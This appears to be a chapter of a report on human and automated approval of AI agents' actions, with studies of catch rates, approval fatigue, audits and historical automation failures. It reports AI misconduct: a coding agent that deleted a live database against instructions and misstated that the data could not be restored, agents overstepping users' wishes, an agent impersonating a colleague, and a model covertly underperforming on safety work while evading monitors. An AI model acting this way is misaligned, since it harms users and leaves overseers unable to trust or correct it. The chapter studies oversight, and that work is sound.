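With p at 60 percent and α at 50 percent, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. After one failure the chance is 21 percent, and after two it is 14 percent.

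Wang and colleagues found that having other work can be a reason for an agent to ask its questions sooner. The agent can do that work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from it. An agent with nothing else to do may be better off searching first. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

The best order for answering questions also depends on everything in the queue. In one example, task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't there. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for the third task.

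Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximate its cost. They calculate the cost V of each task alone, then add the extra cost that each pair of tasks causes by sharing the person:

total cost ≈ Σ V(i) + Σ [V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)]

The second sum covers every pair. At each step, the method picks the action with the lowest expected cost by this estimate. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs averaged 0.07 percent above the lowest possible. The table compares the method with three common rules.

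| Rule | Average saving from the new method |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 30.6% |

The measured burden includes delays, searches and interruptions to the person. Most of the reduction comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking, since a policy that did this for each task separately produced only slightly more burden than the new method. Coordination between tasks matters more in larger groups, and in simulations with 48 tasks the new method produced 12.1 percent less burden than that policy.

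Wang and colleagues also tested the method with AI agents that had to choose suppliers. When searching was expensive, the method saved 11.2 percent if the person was rarely available and nothing if the person was always available, compared with the policy that ignored other tasks. Each test used only ten sets of four tasks, and the savings varied widely.

Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct. The assistant's mistake in Austin shows why this assumption matters. If some answers are wrong, a question is worth less than it is in the model, and the savings may differ. The model also leaves out agents that act on a guess and people who answer several questions in one sitting.

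A permission prompt differs from a request for information because an agent can't find a person's consent in old records. If no search can help and the agents have no other work, the model implies that the person should first answer the question whose delay would do the most harm. In San Francisco, that would have been the question from the car in front of the ambulance.

### Taking a decision back

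An agent can also stop waiting and decide for itself. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), using software assistants that managed meetings for their research group at the University of Southern California. If someone was running late, the assistant had to decide whether to delay the meeting or ask its user.

In the first version, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. This led one assistant to cancel the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

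Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a plan for handing the decision back and forth. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent does. The plan can also include a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. The value of asking and then taking the decision back at time T is:

value = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

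P(t) is the probability density of the person answering at time t. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the person's and the agent's decisions, and W is the loss from waiting. The first part covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers calculated a value of 14.8 if the assistant decided at once, −277 if it waited as long as the user took to answer, and 41.9 if it asked and later took the decision back. The units are arbitrary, but the order shows the advantage of a temporary handoff when people usually decide better than the assistant but sometimes fail to answer.

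About ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the change, the assistants did not repeat their earlier serious mistakes. However, the researchers tested their own system on their own group, and the worst result of a bad decision was a wasted meeting. Users could also forbid an assistant from acting alone in particular situations.

A driverless car at a dark traffic light could follow a similar plan: request confirmation, wait 30 seconds, then treat the intersection as a four-way stop. If its confidence were lower, it could pull over to allow more time for an answer. Next to a school bus, it should keep waiting, because another minute's delay does very little harm and a wrong decision could kill a child.

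## Measuring what human approval of AI agents catches

Coding agents are a good place to test how many mistakes an approval step catches, because they ask for permission many times a day.

### What the person sees and what an automated reviewer does

When a coding agent needs permission to run a command, it shows the user the text of the command and, by default, waits. With OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Codex works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit those in the project and run local commands. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox, for example to reach the internet.

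*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most products show a raw command on a single line. That is often too little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script, which the prompt does not show.

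An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that answers approval requests in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. The reviewer checks almost everything else in two stages. A fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one, which reasons in writing, rechecks whatever the fast check flagged. The reviewer sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to talk the reviewer into a bad decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex has a similar reviewer, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that turning it on changes only who answers the requests, so the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

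### Anthropic's planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of human and automated review. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

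The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also counted the disagreements, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only the testers, by only the reviewer, and by neither.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
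| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, six more than the reviewer alone. If people's misses were unrelated to the reviewer's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed. They caught six, probably because some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

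With this many testers, the margin of error on the human catch rate is only about two percentage points. But the testers may not have behaved as developers would. They had no code of their own to lose and may have cared mostly about finishing the session. However, the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, both of which should have made them more careful. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. Its announcement does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot check how obvious the danger was.

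The experiment did not measure needless refusals, so a reviewer that blocked every request would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier tests fill part of this gap. On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its own staff, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic has since improved the reviewer but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

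### What ordinary use shows

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many, since most commands are harmless. OpenAI's figures show how high a reasonable rate can be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a person for approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720, or 99 percent. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

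Anthropic's figure for plans is more informative. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. These users approve nearly every command, but they evidently push back when they can read what the agent intends and still have time to change its direction. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous, though, since the user may just have wanted something else.

OpenAI also tested its reviewer on artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, and the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of them, close to Anthropic's 89 percent. OpenAI did not test people on the same cases, so its result supports only Anthropic's finding about automated review.

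Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, based on how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something, without an explicit request, that was at least as serious as deleting data from a live database. The figure was 2.4 percent for flagged sessions with automated review.

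These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then occur in about six manual sessions and seven automated ones per 100,000, and automated mode would no longer have an advantage. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

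Under "manual approval", a person may not have seen the harmful action. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and some of these rules allow practically anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, which may explain part of its advantage. A company could also ignore them while keeping human approval.

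Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25 percent more *pull requests* (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project). The figure does not show how much of the difference came from removing the wait, because the most productive developers may have been the first to switch. The number of changes is also a poor guide to their value.

### Independent tests

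No independent study repeats Anthropic's comparison exactly. In the closest one, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each action, using automated review, or writing their own rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the self-written rules stopped less overreach than either alternative, and that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. This fits Anthropic's finding that approval often fails, but it does not confirm the size of the gap.

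*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the prompt looks fine unless the user knows what went into the file.

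In the experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. One group saw a short description of the action, and another also saw its exact details. A third saw all of this plus the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but the display connected them in a single statement of what the action would do. The table compares results for the simplest and most developed displays with those of two other experiments.

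| Experiment | Reviewers | How often a problem was present | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt | 1,053 | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | Half of requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, connected facts | 20 | Half of requests | 76% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, finished code | 36 | Hidden defect in a third of tasks | 39% |

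People did better in all three independent tests than in Anthropic's, most likely because problems were common in them. Someone who finds a problem in every second request has good reason to keep looking, while a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a bad one. The volunteers were also only reviewing requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to code at the same time. Anthropic's figure of 13.6 percent is therefore probably closer to what happens in practice, and the higher figures reflect how well people can do when they expect problems.

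Most of the improvement from better displays came from adding information. Connecting the facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further eight percentage points compared with the log, but that difference could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8 percent with the simplest display to 14 percent with the most developed one.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programmers review finished code. Programmers asked an agent to write short functions, some of which contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of whether an approval step works. Time spent was a better sign. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found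 the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64 percent of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. The survey gives little sign that developers took more care when more was at stake. For six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could injure people reported more approval without close review than other developers did. These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible. Still, the results weaken the objection that Anthropic's testers were careless only because the code was not theirs.

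### How much of the problem is fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means people pay less attention to prompts after answering many of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Part of this fall may come from a change in which testers were still answering. A tester who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads each command, so the late group may have contained more people who never read closely. Even if fatigue caused the whole fall, keeping every tester as alert as at the start would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6 percent to about 17 percent, and more than four in five dangerous commands would still have gone through.

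This matters for proposals to solve the problem by asking less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of requests and then gets worse:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 50 percent chance of refusing the fiftieth request if it is dangerous. In this simulation, 42 percent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent 64 percent of all actions, and that share rose to 57 percent when the reviewer was sent every action.

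That result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges. The curve starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17 percent. Fewer prompts would probably help, but people also need prompts they can understand and a reason to read them.

Records from real projects show a similar drift over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the study did not measure code quality, so it could not rule out that the agents had improved and that approving more of their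 work was reasonable.

### What the wait costs

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the connected facts. At those speeds, someone would need between three and seven hours to review the 720 requests in OpenAI's example. If the seven actions the automated reviewer refused were the only harmful ones, and people caught them at the rates in the experiment, each catch would take an hour or slightly more of review with either display. This estimate is optimistic, because people catch a smaller share of harmful requests when such requests are rare. Whether an hour is too long depends on what the harmful action would have done.

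The agent may wait much longer than the person spends deciding, especially if one person has to answer many agents. For the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that was probably time in a queue.

Such delays often do little harm. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents for real use. Of the 53 who answered a question about response time, 66 percent said their systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

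Of the 20 projects studied in depth, 15 could run in the background, and some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. But survey respondents were asked about the total time to a response, not about waiting for approval. Waiting two minutes at each of 30 approval prompts would also add an hour to a task.

Some agents can't wait minutes for human approval. Five of the 20 projects, including voice agents that talk to people at normal speed, needed immediate responses. Hsu and colleagues give the example of software that accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each payment.

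There appears to be no published case in which investigators traced a death, an injury or a major financial loss to an AI agent waiting at a permission prompt. This is weak evidence that such waits are harmless, because people rarely investigate ordinary delays. If an intruder got in while a security fix waited overnight for approval, investigators would probably blame the original flaw.

When every action needs approval, people turn off the prompts and can end up reviewing nothing. This is the better-documented harm. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that users had approved actions automatically in 80 of them, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

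Some experienced users replace approval with supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they more often let the agent continue without asking, but also interrupt it more often. Supervision works best for mistakes that take time to develop, since a person watching the screen may not be able to stop a deletion that takes a second.

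### How to audit an approval step

An organisation that relies on human approval can test whether that approval works. Few are likely to have the records they need to do so, since only 20 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. Four measurements cover most of what an auditor needs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
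| Approval latency | Time from the request until the answer takes effect; give the median and the slowest tenth | A long wait may be time in a queue, not time spent reading |
| Rejection rate | Refused requests divided by all answered requests | A low rate is correct if nearly all requests are harmless |
| Edit rate | Share of requests that the person changed before approving | Software may record a conditional approval as an ordinary one |
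| Catch rate | Planted errors stopped, divided by planted errors shown | Frequent planted errors make reviewers unusually alert |

Only the catch rate directly measures whether people stop mistakes. The other three measures can reveal reflexive approval, but they cannot prove that people check carefully. Yu and colleagues found longer waits together with fewer comments, so a slow response does not necessarily mean that someone checked carefully.

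Planted errors need to be harmless and rare, so planting enough of them to measure a catch rate takes time. About 100 give a rate accurate to within ten percentage points. If one request in 200 contains a planted error, reaching 100 takes 20,000 requests, or 20 working days for 20 people who each answer 50 a day. The auditor should spread the planted errors across the working day to see whether people catch fewer of them later in the day, and should also count how many harmless requests people refuse.

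Telling reviewers immediately that an error was planted can distort the next result. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that a warning may improve attention only briefly.

An auditor also has to find out who did the checking. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where an engineer had an AI agent read the code, checked the agent's findings and then decided. The system recorded a single approval, as it would have if the engineer had passed along the agent's verdict without reading it.

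## Counting the losses from letting machines act

A reviewer who stops only one dangerous command in seven may still be worth having if that command would have ruined the company. To judge this, a rule-maker needs to know how much harm can result from letting a machine act. Official investigators have examined three large cases: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003, and Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012.

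### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose when it was already high. Boeing countered this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS pushed again five seconds later.

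The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On three flights, that sensor gave a false reading.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| Times MCAS activated | About 12 | More than 20 | 4 |
| Did the crew cut power to the stabiliser? | Yes | No | Yes, but power apparently came back on |
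| Outcome | Safe landing | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft. On the first, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the others to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, so the next day's crew lacked vital information. They countered MCAS for several minutes, but their last few corrections were too small.

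Boeing had counted on pilots to respond quickly. Federal guidance assumed that a crew would recognise and react to such a fault within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents but told the committee it could find no record of telling the FAA.

Four seconds was a reasonable estimate of how soon pilots would move the controls. Both Lion Air captains pulled back on the control column within about three seconds. On earlier 737s, pulling back would have interrupted an automatic nose-down movement, but Boeing had disabled this feature while MCAS was active. The crew that survived took three minutes and 40 seconds to find the right response, 55 times the four seconds assumed in the guidance.

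The NTSB found a weakness in Boeing's simulator tests that helps explain the gap. Boeing's engineers simulated the stabiliser movement but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore dealt with one clear symptom instead of the several confusing ones the airline pilots faced.

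In theory, the pilots were humans on the loop. After the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". But Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval, and most crews could not supervise it because they did not know it existed.

Requiring the pilots to approve each nose-down push by MCAS might have prevented both crashes, but the same faulty sensor was also setting off the stall warning, so an alarmed crew might have approved. Comparing the two sensors would have been a better safeguard, because they differed by 20 degrees or more. Turning MCAS off when they disagreed would have done little harm, since its main purpose was to make the aircraft handle like earlier models.

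The FAA had 132 days between the two crashes to ground the 737 MAX, much longer than the pilots had to intervene. After the Lion Air crash, it sent airlines a list of symptoms and told crews to cut power to the stabiliser. It deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft because it thought the unfamiliar name might confuse crews. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling hard to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, they apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after that crash.

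The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blames Boeing and the FAA. Both said the certification had followed the rules. The airline's maintenance also contributed to the first crash, because the replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars.

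The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when nobody would have time to examine each target. But in 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Even if the software misclassified just one flight in a thousand as a missile, it would flag 41 friendly aircraft and only nine real missiles.

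An interceptor destroys its target soon after launch, so a person could avert the loss only by preventing the shot. The board could not determine whether the operators could have done so, because there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. An operator would also have needed better information than the software had. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries had little contact with other radars. A Patriot operator asked to approve a shot might therefore have had nothing to contradict the false classification, unlike the crew of USS Vincennes, who had the airliner's correct altitude on a screen but missed it.

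The board nevertheless recommended more operator control, along with better identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing advised crews to operate the system manually and to avoid "autonomous fire units". The phrase may refer to batteries that have lost contact with their headquarters rather than ones that fire by themselves.

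Manual operation could also have led to deaths. The Patriots stopped at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably all nine, and none caused damage or casualties. The board did not estimate how many would have got through if operators had taken longer over each decision.

### Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without a person approving each one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a legal order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes how an update to this router went wrong.

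A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that had once activated it. Knight had also moved the code that signaled to the old function that an order was complete, without retesting the function. On 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

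In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

People at Knight had time to prevent the faulty trading, because an internal system began sending emails about the old function at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Staff received 97 of these emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and people generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. The monitoring screen was also delayed and did not show the account's limit.

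No person could have approved 1,500 trades a second, so Knight needed an automatic way to stop the router. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router almost at once. It might also have stopped legitimate trading at times, because the account held other positions.

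### An AI agent with access to a live database

Losses caused by AI agents rarely get an official investigation. The best-known case from 2025 became public because the user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, posted about it as it happened. That July, he was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which could run commands on the application's live database. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but no technical barrier enforced this instruction.

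The agent deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. The lasting loss was small, but the case shows that a human is in the loop only if the agent cannot act until someone approves, and that telling it to ask first is not enough.

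Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied how errors develop in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents on test tasks. The original error typically came about 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A person who reviews only the last step may therefore see the result of a mistake made much earlier.

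Undoing an agent's work can also take more than resetting the agent. In one of the study's examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply that never came. Resetting the agent would not have changed the account name back. The researchers judged that restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. An AI model classified the runs, and because the sample contained only failures, the study does not show how often agents fail.

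### Copies, speed and permanence

Human operators usually make mistakes one at a time, but machines running the same software can all fail together. Suppose that 1,000 machines each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful error on any given day. The average is one error a day, whether or not the errors are connected. What changes is how far a single day can depart from that average:

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

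Here n is the number of machines, p is each machine's chance of an error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two machines. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about one. A day with ten or more errors would then occur roughly once in 25,000 years. If ρ is one, the standard deviation is about 32. Nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day all 1,000 machines fail, which a company that can absorb one loss a day may not survive.

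The 737 MAX was between these extremes. Every aircraft had the same design flaw, but the sensors failed separately, so the FAA had 132 days to act. Copies of an AI agent can share both a flaw and its trigger, for example if thousands of them read the same misleading web page on the same morning.

Human errors can also be correlated, because people who share a manual or a training course can make the same mistake, as reactor operators did at Davis-Besse and then at Three Mile Island. Shared software has the advantage that one update can correct every copy.

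The faster harm happens, the less a human on the loop can prevent. When a loss grows at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the time people take to notice, decide and act. If Knight's staff had responded twice as fast, the company might still have lost about $230 million. With a Patriot interceptor, most of the harm happens in a single moment, so a supervisor who reacts afterwards cannot save anyone.

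Approval before an action is most valuable when the action is irreversible. Lemkin got his data back, but Knight could only sell its unwanted shares at whatever price the market offered. Even a reversal can cause new harm, because an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it already made. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as it did when fighter pilots hit the ground before the Air Force installed automatic recovery.

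### When the agent's aims are not the user's

MCAS and Knight's router followed their code in situations their designers had not foreseen. An AI agent may also have acquired aims in training that conflict with its user's. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. The company thought openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The finding is evidence that an agent's aims can differ from its user's, but it does not show how much damage this causes in practice.

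This risk makes an approval step harder to test. Planted errors give a fair estimate of the catch rate only if real errors are about as easy to spot. An agent that is concealing something could make a harmful request look routine, and reviewers would then catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. A permission prompt also shows only what the agent proposes to do, so it gives reviewers no chance to object to work the agent has quietly done badly or left out.

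### Why famous cases cannot settle the comparison

The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, more than nine times as many as the attack on USS Stark, and the deaths on Stark were only partly due to withheld autonomy. These totals don't show that letting machines act is the greater danger, because they leave out *exposure*, the number of occasions on which each kind of loss could have happened.

Suppose machines take a million actions a day without approval and cause ten disasters a year. People approve another thousand actions a day, and delays in approval cause one disaster a year. A list of famous cases would include ten times as many disasters caused by machines as by delays, although the actions that need approval have a hundred times as many disasters per action.

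Even with good records, the loss rate depends on what the analyst divides the losses by. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. Those aircraft were also 18 percent of the 11 targets in the board's account of friendly fire and missile defence. A pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly would want the first figure, while a commander deciding whether to trust the next launch would want the second. To calculate a rate for losses from waiting, an analyst would need the number of approval requests, which few organisations record.

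Machines and people may also do different work. Accident rates can make a machine look safer than it is when it gets the easier work, as on Washington's Metro. In other fields, people use automation for tasks that are too fast or dangerous for a person, which makes the machine look less safe than it is.

Selection bias also affects both lists of cases. The House committee alone collected about 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX. The SEC could act against Knight because the broker had broken a rule on controlling automated trading, but no regulator investigates a broker that loses money by taking too long to approve a sensible trade. With AI agents, even harms from delegation can go unrecorded, since a company that restores a deleted database from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. An analyst cannot assume that these gaps cancel out.

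Some cases, such as the Uber crash in Tempe, belong on both the list of harms from letting machines act and the list of harms from withholding autonomy. The Washington Metro collision happened under automatic control, but its best-known result was 15 years of manual driving. Anyone who assigns each case to only one list partly decides the comparison before adding up the losses.

A fair comparison would need a randomized trial of similar tasks with and without approval, like the Rwandan eye-screening trial. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which was not randomized.

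## Calculating whether an approval step is worth its delay

Nobody can yet say whether waiting for people or letting machines act does more harm overall, but most rule-makers face a smaller question. They have one kind of action and one possible approval step, and they want to know whether the step would prevent more harm than it causes. An approval step pays when:

p × d × H > D + R + F

On the left, p is the chance that a proposed action is harmful, d is the catch rate and H is the harm one such action does. The right side contains the losses from delay (D), from the use of the reviewer's time (R) and from good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses (F). All three are averaged over every request, because harmless actions have to wait too.

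### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent works on a company's systems. Each action that needs approval has a 0.1 percent chance of doing $50,000 of damage, and delay and review together cost $15. The catch rates, 13.6 percent for people and 89 percent for the automated reviewer, come from Anthropic's planted-command experiment. The other figures are invented.

| | Catches 13.6% | Catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
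| Harm prevented per action, if H is $50,000 | $6.80 | $44.50 |
| Net result after $15 of delay and review | −$8.20 | +$29.50 |
| Harm prevented per action, if H is $5 million | $680 | $4,450 |
| Net result after $15 of delay and review | +$665 | +$4,435 |
| Smallest harm for which the step pays | About $110,000 | About $17,000 |

With $50,000 at stake, only the strong reviewer saves more than it costs. With $5 million at stake, even the weak reviewer does, although it still misses most of the harm. Both reviewers cost $15 per check in this example so that only their catch rates differ. In practice, an automated reviewer answers much faster, and at ten cents per check it would be worth using for any harm above about $112.

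The $15 figure excludes the cost of wrongly refusing good actions. This cost is tiny for Claude Code's automated reviewer, because needless blocks are rare and, as Anthropic reports, the agent has to retry only once after each. A person's refusal may stop the work until someone resolves it. If people refuse 8 percent of harmless requests and each refusal costs $20, that adds an average of $1.60 per harmless request.

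A company that already has an automated reviewer should count only the additional harm a person would prevent. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped six of the 1,053 commands that the automated reviewer would have allowed, or 0.57 percent. At that rate, adding human review is worth about 28 cents an action when $50,000 is at stake and $28 when $5 million is. If each review costs $15, it is worth its cost only when the possible harm exceeds about $2.6 million. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone who sees only such changes may read them more carefully than the testers did.

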